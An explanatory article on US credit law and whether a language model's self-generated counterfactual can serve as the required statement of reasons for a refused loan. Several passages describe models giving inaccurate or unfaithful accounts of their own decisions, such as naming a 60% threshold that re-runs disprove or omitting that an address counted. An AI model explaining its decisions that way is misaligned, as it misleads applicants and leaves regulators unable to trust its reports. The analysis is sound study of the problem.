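# Can an AI model's own counterfactual explanation satisfy the legal duty to explain an adverse decision?

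## What a self-generated counterfactual is and why a decision-maker might send one

In US law, an adverse action is a refusal or a worsening of terms that obliges the decision-maker to send the person affected an adverse action notice. For example, a lender might decline a loan, or an insurer might charge more because of something in a credit report. In credit, the notice must state the specific principal reasons for the denial, meaning the factors that mainly caused it, or offer to provide them on request. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision, as the National Consumer Law Center explained to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee (NCLC, 2026).

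Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can offer a new kind of reason for a decision. When such a model has made or shaped a lending decision, the lender can ask it what would have changed the outcome and get a fluent answer such as "Had your card balance been lower, you would have been approved." This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change.

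Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to explain opaque models without having to understand their internal workings. Usually, a program searches for a counterfactual by changing the input slightly and rerunning the model until the decision changes. With a self-generated counterfactual, the deciding model writes the statement about its own decision without running the altered case. The statement is therefore a prediction of what the model would have done, and it can be wrong.

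### One refused loan

Suppose a loan applicant earns $48,000 a year and has 14 months of credit history, two late payments and a card utilisation of 82%, meaning that their credit card balances total 82% of the cards' combined limit. The lender gives these four facts to a language model, which refuses the loan. When asked what would have changed the decision, the model generates the sentence "had your utilisation been 60%, I would have approved".

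To check, someone at the lender opens a new session, enters the same application with utilisation at 60%, and gets another refusal. They keep lowering the figure, and the model approves only when it reaches 45%. Putting an altered application through the same model in a new session is called a fresh re-run. The session has to be new because the original refusal can bias the second answer if it is still in the conversation, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out.

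The "decision boundary" in that title separates all the possible applications the model would approve from those it would refuse. If this applicant's income, history and late payments stay the same, the boundary is at 45% utilisation, but the model's explanation put it at 60%.

Mayne and colleagues judge a counterfactual by two properties. Write f for the model, x for the original application and x′ for the altered one, with f(x) = refuse. The counterfactual is valid if f(x′) = approve on a fresh re-run. It is minimal if it is valid and no other approved application lies closer to x. Here is how three possible sentences would fare, supposing that the model approves at every utilisation from 45% down and that utilisation is the only thing allowed to change:

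| "Had your utilisation been ..." | Fresh re-run | Valid? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | refused | no | no |
| 45% | approved | yes | yes |
| 10% | approved | yes | no |

The 10% sentence is true but not very useful, because an applicant who followed it would pay off nearly all of their card debt when paying off about half would be enough.

When other features may change too, we need a measure of distance to decide which counterfactual is closer. Mayne and colleagues mainly use Gower's distance, which divides the gap on each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Going from 82% to 45% on a scale of 0 to 100 is a gap of 0.37, which averages to about 0.09 over four features. If having one fewer late payment, on a scale of 0 to 10, would also have flipped the decision, that would be the minimal counterfactual, because its distance is only 0.025. But the applicant couldn't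 use it as advice, because the late payment has already happened. None of the seven models that Mayne and colleagues tested could reliably produce statements that were both valid and minimal, even on cases with no more than four features.

A counterfactual can have both properties and still mislead. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model's decision depended on. Suppose the file also contained the applicant's address, and the model was stricter with people from that neighbourhood. With a different postcode, the same applicant would have got the loan even at 82% utilisation. The sentence "had your utilisation been 45%, I would have approved" would still prove true in a fresh re-run, but neither the applicant nor a regulator reading the letter would learn from it that the address had mattered.

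An applicant may also use the counterfactual to seek recourse, which is a change they can make that would win a favourable decision later. Suppose their cards have a combined limit of $10,000 and they owe $8,200. If they believe the 60% sentence, they will pay off $2,200, apply again and probably be refused again. Following the 45% sentence would have meant paying off $3,700, but that sentence was true of the model on the day of the decision. Even then, it wouldn't guarantee approval later, because the rest of their file will have changed by the time they reapply, and the lender may have changed the model.

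### Who decided, and who wrote the reasons

In the example, the same language model refuses the loan and writes the reason. Lenders can also use language models in other ways that produce a letter with the same wording, and the applicant cannot tell from the letter which method the lender used.

When a model both makes a decision and explains it, the explanation is a self-report, and there may be no separate record of reasons to check it against. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes an attempt to build such a system, in which the explanation is part of generating the decision, and examines how useful it is in a real mortgage approval setting.

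In a different arrangement, a conventional scoring model makes the decision and a language model explains it in words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the steps. A random forest (a statistical model that pools the results of many decision trees) predicts that an applicant is a bad credit risk. A method called SHAP then gives each input a number showing how far it raised or lowered that prediction. A language model then writes a letter from a prompt containing the three inputs with the largest numbers, the applicant's details and the typical values among approved applicants. One sample letter gives the length of the loan as the main factor against the applicant, at 48 months compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants.

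The language model in that pipeline had no part in the refusal. It can still misstate the reasons, and Van den Bulck and colleagues found plausible but false statements in the letters. These are errors in putting the SHAP values into words, so an auditor can catch them by comparing the letter with the values on file, but a self-explaining model has no such file. Commercial versions of the drafting step are already on sale. XylityTech's sales page *Generative AI for Lending* offers to draft adverse action notices and warns that generic AI tools insert reason codes that don't match the ones the underwriting system produced.

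The accuracy of a language model's explanation depends a good deal on whether it receives the scoring model's reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this on a dataset of 39,239 consumer loans. They trained two scoring models to predict default, a simple logistic regression and XGBoost, which is more complex and built from decision trees, and ranked the inputs by how much they had counted in individual predictions. When they gave that ranking to three commercial language models, the models almost always reproduced the right set of top factors. When they withheld it and asked the models to work out the ranking themselves, agreement was generally low. Worked examples in the prompt helped with the logistic regression but not consistently with XGBoost. So a lender that asks a chatbot "why did our scorecard decline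 this person?" without supplying the scorecard's output will get a guess about another model's decision, not a self-report or a translation of the scorecard's reasons.

Finally, a person may decide and have a model draft the reasons. The draft is right if it matches what is in the loan officer's head and notes. In practice, this arrangement can be hard to separate from one in which the model explains its own decision. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI tools score business borrowers and draft the loan memo before the bankers meet, often without updating their own rules. If the bankers nearly always follow the score, it is hard to argue that they made the decision. A fair test is whose answer would have had to change for the applicant to get the money. If it is the language model's, the lender is relying on the model's account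 of itself, even if a banker signed the letter.

### Why a lender would want to send it

A decision-maker might send a self-generated counterfactual mostly because it takes almost no extra work. The model has already processed the applicant's file, so one more prompt is enough to get a reason. Searching for a tested counterfactual takes many extra runs for each applicant and a program that someone has to build and maintain. SHAP, which scores each input's contribution to a decision, was made for models with a fixed list of inputs. A language model that reads bank statements and a covering letter has no such list, and a table of scores for several thousand words would help nobody.

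The result is also readable, unlike the output of the standard tools. Van den Bulck and colleagues observe that an applicant can't be expected to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means, and they cite earlier studies in which lay readers preferred a written narrative to the raw numbers. A counterfactual is also specific to the applicant. "Balances too high relative to limits" could be sent to many people, but "Had your utilisation been 60%" gives the applicant a target and sounds as though somebody has looked at the file.

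A compliance officer can confirm all of that by reading the sentence, but can't tell from reading it whether it is true.

### How far language models already make these decisions

The surveys are less useful here than their headlines suggest, because most of them count every kind of AI, including credit scorecards built with machine learning.

Language models are widely used in lending and finance, but few firms let them decide alone. The best recent evidence is a British survey of 196 financial firms, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the firms use AI, and generative AI makes up 56% of the systems they reported. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% have deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), but only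 2% have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% use agents, or plan to within the next year, for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes.

The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of the financial firms surveyed worldwide are adopting generative AI, and 54% use some kind of AI in credit risk modelling, at least as a pilot. Only half have adopted any explainable-AI method. Hallucinations and unreliable outputs are among the top risks for 70% of the firms, while 37% are concerned about explainability. A self-generated counterfactual raises both concerns, because it is an explanation that may itself be false. In US consumer lending, two-thirds of 106 lenders surveyed in August 2025 had carried out a generative AI strategy or expected to by 2026, The Credit Union Connection reported. Zest AI, which sells lending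 software, commissioned that survey, and a "strategy" may be only a customer-service chatbot.

AI use looks further along in hiring. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 73% of US hiring managers said they use AI in hiring decisions and 65% said AI rejects applicants before any human reviews them. Those figures come from MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), which polled 1,000 human resources employees. In a separate Resume Genius survey of 1,500 people who hire, screening résumés was the most common use of AI, at 58%. MyPerfectResume and Resume Genius both sell résumé help to jobseekers and have some interest in alarming them. HR Dive reports more modest results from a survey of nearly 1,400 workers, in which 35% of companies that use AI in hiring reject candidates on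 its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% do so only at the start.

Most of these figures, too, combine language models with older software. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reports one exception, a finding by the testing company TestGorilla that 21% of US organisations use generative AI to conduct at least initial interviews. Hiring is probably where a language model most often makes the decision itself, because résumés and interviews are already text, but none of these surveys measured this.

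*Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a brief from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that insurers use AI in underwriting, pricing and claims. In a survey conducted by 16 states, 84% of health insurers said they use AI or machine learning in some capacity. It is unclear how much of that involves language models. A speaker in the August 2026 meeting materials of NAIC (2026) distinguished predictive AI, which scores and ranks and is common in pricing and claims triage, from generative AI, which drafts and summarises and "can sound confident when it is wrong". If insurers keep the two roles separate, the usual insurance letter will put a predictive model's score into words.

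### Five questions about the 60% sentence

Whether the lender in the example may put the model's sentence in its notice depends on the answers to these questions, in this order:

1. Does the duty to explain call for a counterfactual at all, or for something else, such as a list of the factors that counted against the applicant?
2. Is the statement true of the model? At 60% utilisation the model still refused.
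3. Does it leave out the real reason? A corrected figure of 45% could still hide the part that the address played.
4. Does acting on it work, so that an applicant who pays down the cards and comes back gets the loan?
5. If the statement is false, who is liable: the deployer, meaning the lender that used the model to decide, or the developer that built or sold it?

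## What US credit law requires a lender to say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in lending, gives people who are refused credit a right to know the reasons. Congress added this right in 1976, at 15 U.S.C. 1691(d). Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what the lender must send and by when. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it in numbered comments. Lenders pay close attention to these comments because the Act protects a lender that follows them in good faith.

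*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind the duty, both of which a false reason defeats. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their position or correct mistakes in their files.

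### Who must send a notice, and when

The duty falls on the creditor, which Regulation B defines as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A lender keeps the duty even if it rents its model from a software company. An offer on substantially worse terms than requested counts as adverse action only if the applicant doesn't accept it. Closing an account or worsening its terms also counts, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class.

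The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also give notice within 30 days of acting against an existing account, and within 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't accept. If the lender offers reasons only on request, the applicant has 60 days after the notice to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Business borrowers with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

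A lender that gives reasons only on request may therefore write them up to 120 days after it received the application. That delay is risky with a language model, because if nobody recorded why the model refused the application, someone has to query it later, and by then the vendor may have replaced it. The applicant has a right to the reasons for the original refusal, and a newer model's assessment of the file cannot substitute for them.

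### How specific a reason must be

Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the adverse action. Under the regulation, it is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or policies, or didn't reach a qualifying score. Saying that its AI system did not approve the application would be equally insufficient.

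Comment 9(b)(2)-2 also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Regulation B's sample forms let a lender tick common reasons, but under Appendix C, ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not the form's "insufficient credit references". Software that drafts notices from a fixed set of reason codes can easily make this mistake.

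However, the stated reason can be very short. Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Comment 9(b)(2)-4 requires the lender to disclose a factor that was an actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

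The words "credit card utilisation" could therefore be enough for the applicant with 82% card utilisation. The lender doesn't have to give the 82%, or the 45% that would have led to approval. The next section covers whether the lender may send a counterfactual instead of those three words.

### Which reasons are the principal ones

Regulation B doesn't define "principal". Comment 9(b)(2)-1 doesn't set a number of reasons, but it says that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Under comment 9(b)(2)-4, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

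The lender can choose how to identify those factors. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 gives two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allows any other that produces substantially similar results. In both methods, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

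Suppose that a points-based scorecard had refused the applicant in the example, and that the lender wants to give two reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 | 41 | 11 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 8 | 31 | 19 |
| Late payments | 18 | 29 | 11 | 30 | 12 |
| Card utilisation | 8 | 25 | 17 | 28 | 20 |

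If the lender compares the applicant with applicants near the pass mark, the two reasons are card utilisation and late payments. If it uses all applicants instead, length of credit history replaces late payments. The commentary allows both methods, so the same refusal can lead to two different letters, but both are based on points the applicant actually received on the scorecard.

Choosing which reasons to give is harder when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for this. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. For example, a short credit history and high utilisation might together add 4 points to the model's risk score, though neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.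 The procedure splits the joint 4 points equally, 2 to credit history and 2 to utilisation, so a letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter would. If the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

That doesn't make the Wells Fargo procedure unlawful. Ranking factors by what each would change alone can also miss reasons. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the commentary doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. They find support in it for comparing the applicant with people near the approval threshold, since the notice is meant to explain why this application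 fell short.

### The separate list that comes with a credit score

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It normally lists no more than four factors, although the number of recent credit inquiries can be added as a fifth. The duty also covers employers, landlords and insurers that use consumer reports.

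The lender must also name the company that supplied the report. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when borrowers are denied credit because of their rental history, their rights depend on how the lender got the record.

These key factors explain the score, but the score may not have decided the application. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess a bureau score and six months of bank statements, and refuses the loan because of repeated overdrafts. The bureau's key factors might be a short credit history and high card balances, which could accurately explain the score without being the reason for the refusal. Under comment 9(b)(2)-9, disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so this lender has to send both the key factors and its specific reasons for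 refusing the loan.

The key factors also have to come from whoever calculated the score. A language model given only the score has no access to the factors that lowered it. If the lender asks it anyway, its answer will probably be a guess, like those of the models in Geng and colleagues' test.

### Is a language model a scoring system?

Regulation B recognises two kinds of system for evaluating applicants, and the commentary on reasons treats them differently. Section 1002.2(p) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically, from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", it must meet four conditions:

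1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness.
3. The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictions accurate.

Under section 1002.2(t), every other system is a judgmental system.

A general-purpose language model that reads an application and answers "refuse" fails at least the first two conditions. Its developer trained it on all kinds of text, not on a sample of good and bad borrowers, and built it for many purposes. As the definitions are worded, it is therefore a judgmental system, in the same category as a loan officer. A lender that trained a language model on its own repayment records, validated it and kept revalidating it would have a better case for calling it a scoring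 system.

The commentary on judgmental systems is hard to apply to AI models, however. Comment 9(b)(2)-6 requires the reasons to relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If a model decides alone, there is no such person. Treating the model as the person doesn't help much, because it has processed everything in its prompt, so the lender could name almost anything in the file. If the person is the banker who signs the letter, the banker may have reviewed only the model's recommendation.

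A more sensible reading starts from the rules that cover both kinds of system. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires a lender to give the principal reasons no matter who or what made the decision, and comment 9(b)(2)-2 applies to factors "considered or scored". A statement that leaves out a principal reason doesn't meet the regulation's own requirement. A lender therefore has only a weak argument that it may leave one out because the ban on doing so appears in a comment about scoring systems, 9(b)(2)-4.

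The two example methods in comment 9(b)(2)-5 need a score for each factor, and a language model doesn't assign any. A lender using such a model has to find another way to work out which factors mattered, without an example in the commentary to rely on.

Many lenders will combine a scorecard with a language model. Comment 9(b)(2)-7 covers systems that combine scoring and judgment, and it requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scorecard but the lender refuses them based on a language model's review of their bank statements, the reasons must come from that review. If the scorecard puts the applicant in a grey area and the lender then refuses them based on the language model's review, the reasons must come from both stages. If a fixed rule rejects anyone with, say, a recent bankruptcy, comment 9(b)(2)-8 requires the lender to disclose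 that specific factor.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed complex algorithms in two policy statements that it later withdrew. One of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), stated that the duty to explain an adverse decision still applies when a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons accurately.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives examples of reasons that would probably be inadequate. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender closes a credit line because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type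 of establishment or goods. The CFPB pointed to a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines for behaviour that included shopping at pawn shops and nightclubs.

In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, Eric Mogilnicki and David Stein (2023), lawyers at Covington & Burling, objected that the 2023 circular contradicted the CFPB's own commentary. They pointed out that under one comment a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, and under another it must give the actual reason even when the link to creditworthiness is unclear. Neither comment sets a higher standard for complex models, and the 2022 circular had treated all methods alike. They also complained that the CFPB had consulted nobody and was hostile to new technology.

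Mogilnicki and Stein have a good point about the higher standard. Nothing in the comments they cite makes a reason less adequate because software chose it. Their objection to the shopping example is less convincing, because it depends on what the model used. If the model counted visits to pawn shops, "purchases at pawn shops" names that factor, while "purchasing history" names a much broader category. The lender still wouldn't have to explain why pawn shops counted against the customer. Appendix C makes the same distinction between bank references and credit references. The two sides disagree about how much detail a reason needs, but both accept that a lender may not tick the closest listed reason if it is inaccurate, a rule Mogilnicki and Stein describe as decades old.

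The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The next day, the National Consumer Law Center responded with *Continued Vitality of 67 Withdrawn CFPB Guidance Documents*. Consumer advocates argue that the duty never depended on the circulars. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the Act already requires specific, accurate reasons and that regulators should enforce it.

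The advocates are right on this point. The 2023 circular's closing pages state that such circulars impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the CFPB, so withdrawing them can't have removed any. Shanklin and colleagues also find that the withdrawal didn't affect the statute or the official commentary. But lenders lost a clear statement of how the CFPB would read the rules, and applicants lost a sign that it meant to enforce them. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can also enforce the Act.

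### What regulators expect in 2026

In a final rule of April 22, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 21620), the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group much more than others, even if the lender didn't intend it. The CFPB kept the notice duty and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

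The change makes accurate notices more important. Under the effects test, a regulator examining the model that was stricter with people from one neighbourhood could have compared refusal rates between groups without knowing what the model relied on. Without that test, the case depends more on that information, and the notice is one of the few places where an applicant might see it. Better Markets argues that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking data such as neighbourhood, and that analysing effects is often the only way to detect it. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr also warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. By contrast, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, said in July that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*.

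Bank supervisors haven't filled the gap that the circulars left. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new model risk guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance (OCC Bulletin 2026-13, or SR 26-2) covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models. But it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it (OCC, 2026). The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

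A bank that uses a language model to refuse loans therefore has less guidance on testing it than a bank that uses an ordinary scorecard. Better Markets wants the exclusion reversed. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models but warns that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these models.

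The OCC returned to the subject on November 4, 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to older models. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, but they may expect stronger controls, such as more human oversight and independent validation, where a mistake would do more harm.

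The OCC's framework changes little about explanations. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework's compliance section confirms that AI doesn't alter a bank's legal obligations, and acknowledges that complex and opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no new enforceable requirements, but it may have more influence than that suggests, since banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

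Better Markets criticised the framework within three weeks for ignoring the risk that AI models reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group had just called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Applicants already largely have a right to an explanation, as Better Markets argued in August. Audits would add more, because applicants currently have no practical way to check whether an explanation is true.

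### The test for a stated reason

Each reason a lender gives must be a factor that the system used against the applicant and that was one of the main causes of the refusal. The lender must describe the factor specifically rather than hide it under a broader label, and the notice must include every main cause.

Suppose a lender's letter gives two reasons for a refusal, "credit card utilisation" and "late payments". The letter complies if those were the main causes of the model's decision, and it doesn't need to include figures or advice. If the applicant's neighbourhood was also a main cause, the letter fails because it omits that, even though both stated reasons are true.

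## Whether a counterfactual counts as a statement of reasons

Suppose re-runs show that the model approves at 45% utilisation, and the lender corrects its letter to say "had your utilisation been 45%, I would have approved". The sentence is now true, but Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a change that would have reversed the refusal may involve only one of those reasons, or none.

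### What counterfactual explanations are for

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They argue that telling people this can help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future. If a credit bureau had misreported an applicant's card balances, for instance, a counterfactual that cited those balances would show the applicant which figure to check. But they were writing with European data protection law in mind, and weren't trying to define a principal reason.

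Their method looks for the altered application that is closest to the real one and gets the desired result. A program searches for the x′ that solves this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

As before, x is the original application and x′ the altered one, but the model f now gives each application a score. The target score, such as a pass mark, is y′. The squared term is zero when the altered application's score equals the target, and it grows as the score moves further from it. The distance between the two applications is d(x, x′), and λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to that distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the altered application's score is close enough to the target.

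For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest this formula:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, such as income, the program divides the gap between the original and altered values by the median absolute deviation, MADₖ. This is the median gap between people's values and the median value, and it measures how much the feature varies. A $5,000 rise therefore counts for less where incomes vary widely. The program then adds the results for all the features. This kind of sum tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

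The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their undergraduate grades, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the answer for one student included an impossible undergraduate grade average of −1.6. With the formula above, the same student's undergraduate average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, from 48 to 32.4.

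For both Black students in the example, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race didn't matter, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

### Shortfalls and remedies

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactual explanations with the principal reasons that US credit law requires. Both pick out a few features, but for different purposes. Principal reasons show applicants what the lender held against them, because people deserve to know what dominated a decision about them, whereas a counterfactual shows what would have produced a different result. The two scoring methods in the official commentary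 identify the features on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average, and neither measures how far the applicant is from the decision boundary.

A scorecard example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose the scorecard is different from the one in the previous section, the pass mark is 600, and the applicant scores 570. The table compares the applicant's points, before and after a cut in utilisation that gains the missing 30, with those of the average applicant who just passes.

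| Factor | At 82% utilisation | At 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | −25 | −25 |
| Late payments | −15 | −15 |
| Card utilisation | −10 | +20 |
| Income | +20 | +20 |
| Total difference | −30 | 0 |
| Score | 570 | 600 |

The counterfactual is true, because the applicant would have passed at 45% utilisation. But utilisation is only the third-largest shortfall. The applicant lost 40 points on credit history and late payments combined, four times as many as on utilisation. If the lender sends only the counterfactual, it leaves out the two factors that contributed most to the rejection.

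The right-hand column shows the reason for the mismatch. Cutting utilisation to 45% removes the applicant's 10-point shortfall on that factor and puts them 20 points ahead of the average applicant who just passes. That lead makes up for the poor credit history and late payments without changing either. A counterfactual can reach the pass mark through any factor with enough room for improvement, even if that factor did little to lower the score.

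A counterfactual can even cite a factor that helped the applicant. Suppose raising the applicant's income from $48,000 to $66,000 would also have gained 30 points. Then "had your income been $66,000, you would have been approved" is true as well. Yet income was the applicant's strongest factor, scoring 20 points more than it does for the average applicant who just passes. On that comparison, a lender that gave income as the reason for refusal would be wrong.

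A good argument for counterfactuals is that they can point applicants to something they can change. "Length of credit history" and "late payments" are accurate reasons, but an applicant can't do much about either in the next few months, whereas paying down a card is possible. Congress wanted the notice to educate refused applicants. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to favour counterfactuals, and some scholars have concluded that it does. But in the legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote, applicants are expected to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", and the examples are all shortfalls: short residence in an area, a recent change of job and overextended finances. The passage supports telling people what was wrong with their application, which may not include the easiest way to fix it.

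### What "closest" takes for granted

Someone has to decide which features the search may change. If the aim is to give useful advice, it makes sense to exclude anything the applicant can't change, such as age or race. Barocas and colleagues point out that this is a poor rule for choosing principal reasons, because the excluded features may be the ones the applicant needs to hear about. With race fixed in the law school example, the program could have told the two Black students only about their grades and exam scores. The students might have believed they could control the outcome, and the explanation would have omitted the evidence of discrimination.

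Someone also has to decide how to compare a change in one feature with a change in another. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders with different training data. Another year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of extra income for one lender and $10,000 for the other. The two lenders might therefore give the same person different explanations.

The same thing can happen with the scorecard above. Suppose two lenders use it, and each calculates distance from its own applicants. At both lenders the median absolute deviation of utilisation is 20 percentage points, so the cut from 82% to 45% has a distance of 37 ÷ 20 = 1.85. The $18,000 rise in income is different:

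| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute deviation of income | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Distance of the income change | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Distance of the utilisation change | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Closest counterfactual | income | utilisation |

Both lenders scored the applicant identically, and both statements are true. The statements differ only because Lender A's other applicants have more varied incomes, which has nothing to do with why this application failed.

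A lender decides what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend, so it must also choose which offer the counterfactual should explain how to get. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most profit. The applicant might then learn how to qualify for an expensive loan, but not that a cheaper one was possible or what it would have taken to get it.

### Two profiles at the pass mark

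The main alternative to a counterfactual search is the Wells Fargo procedure, which assigns each factor a share of the difference between the refused applicant's score and an approved profile's score. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*.

With two factors, the calculation needs four scores. Write D for the declined applicant's value and A for the approved profile's value, so that f(D, A) is the score of someone with the applicant's first factor and the approved profile's second. The contribution of the first factor is then:

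E₁ = ½{[f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]}

With two factors, the first factor's contribution is the average effect of switching it, once with the second factor at the applicant's value and once with the second at the approved value. With more factors, the procedure averages the effect over every order in which they could be switched. The contributions always add up to the whole difference in scores, and the largest ones become the reasons in the notice.

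The procedure accepts any approved profile as the reference. Nair and colleagues mention very strong applicants, applicants at some percentile, and the approved point nearest to the refused applicant, which they note is sometimes called a counterfactual. A factor on which the applicant and the reference are identical contributes nothing. If the lender uses the 45% counterfactual as the reference, only utilisation differs, so the procedure assigns it all 30 points. A lender could therefore make the factor in any true one-factor counterfactual the sole principal reason.

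This may be the best technical case for treating a counterfactual as a statement of reasons. It has some support from Shanklin and colleagues, who favour a reference close to the decision boundary, in the direction of the refused applicant. But the result depends on giving the reference profile the applicant's own weaknesses. The nearest approved profile has the same short credit history and late payments, so a comparison with it can't show that either one lowered the applicant's score. A comparison with the average applicant who just passes, who also scores 600, does show this. The commentary's example uses this average, which is the same for everybody, so a lender can't tailor it to hide an awkward reason.

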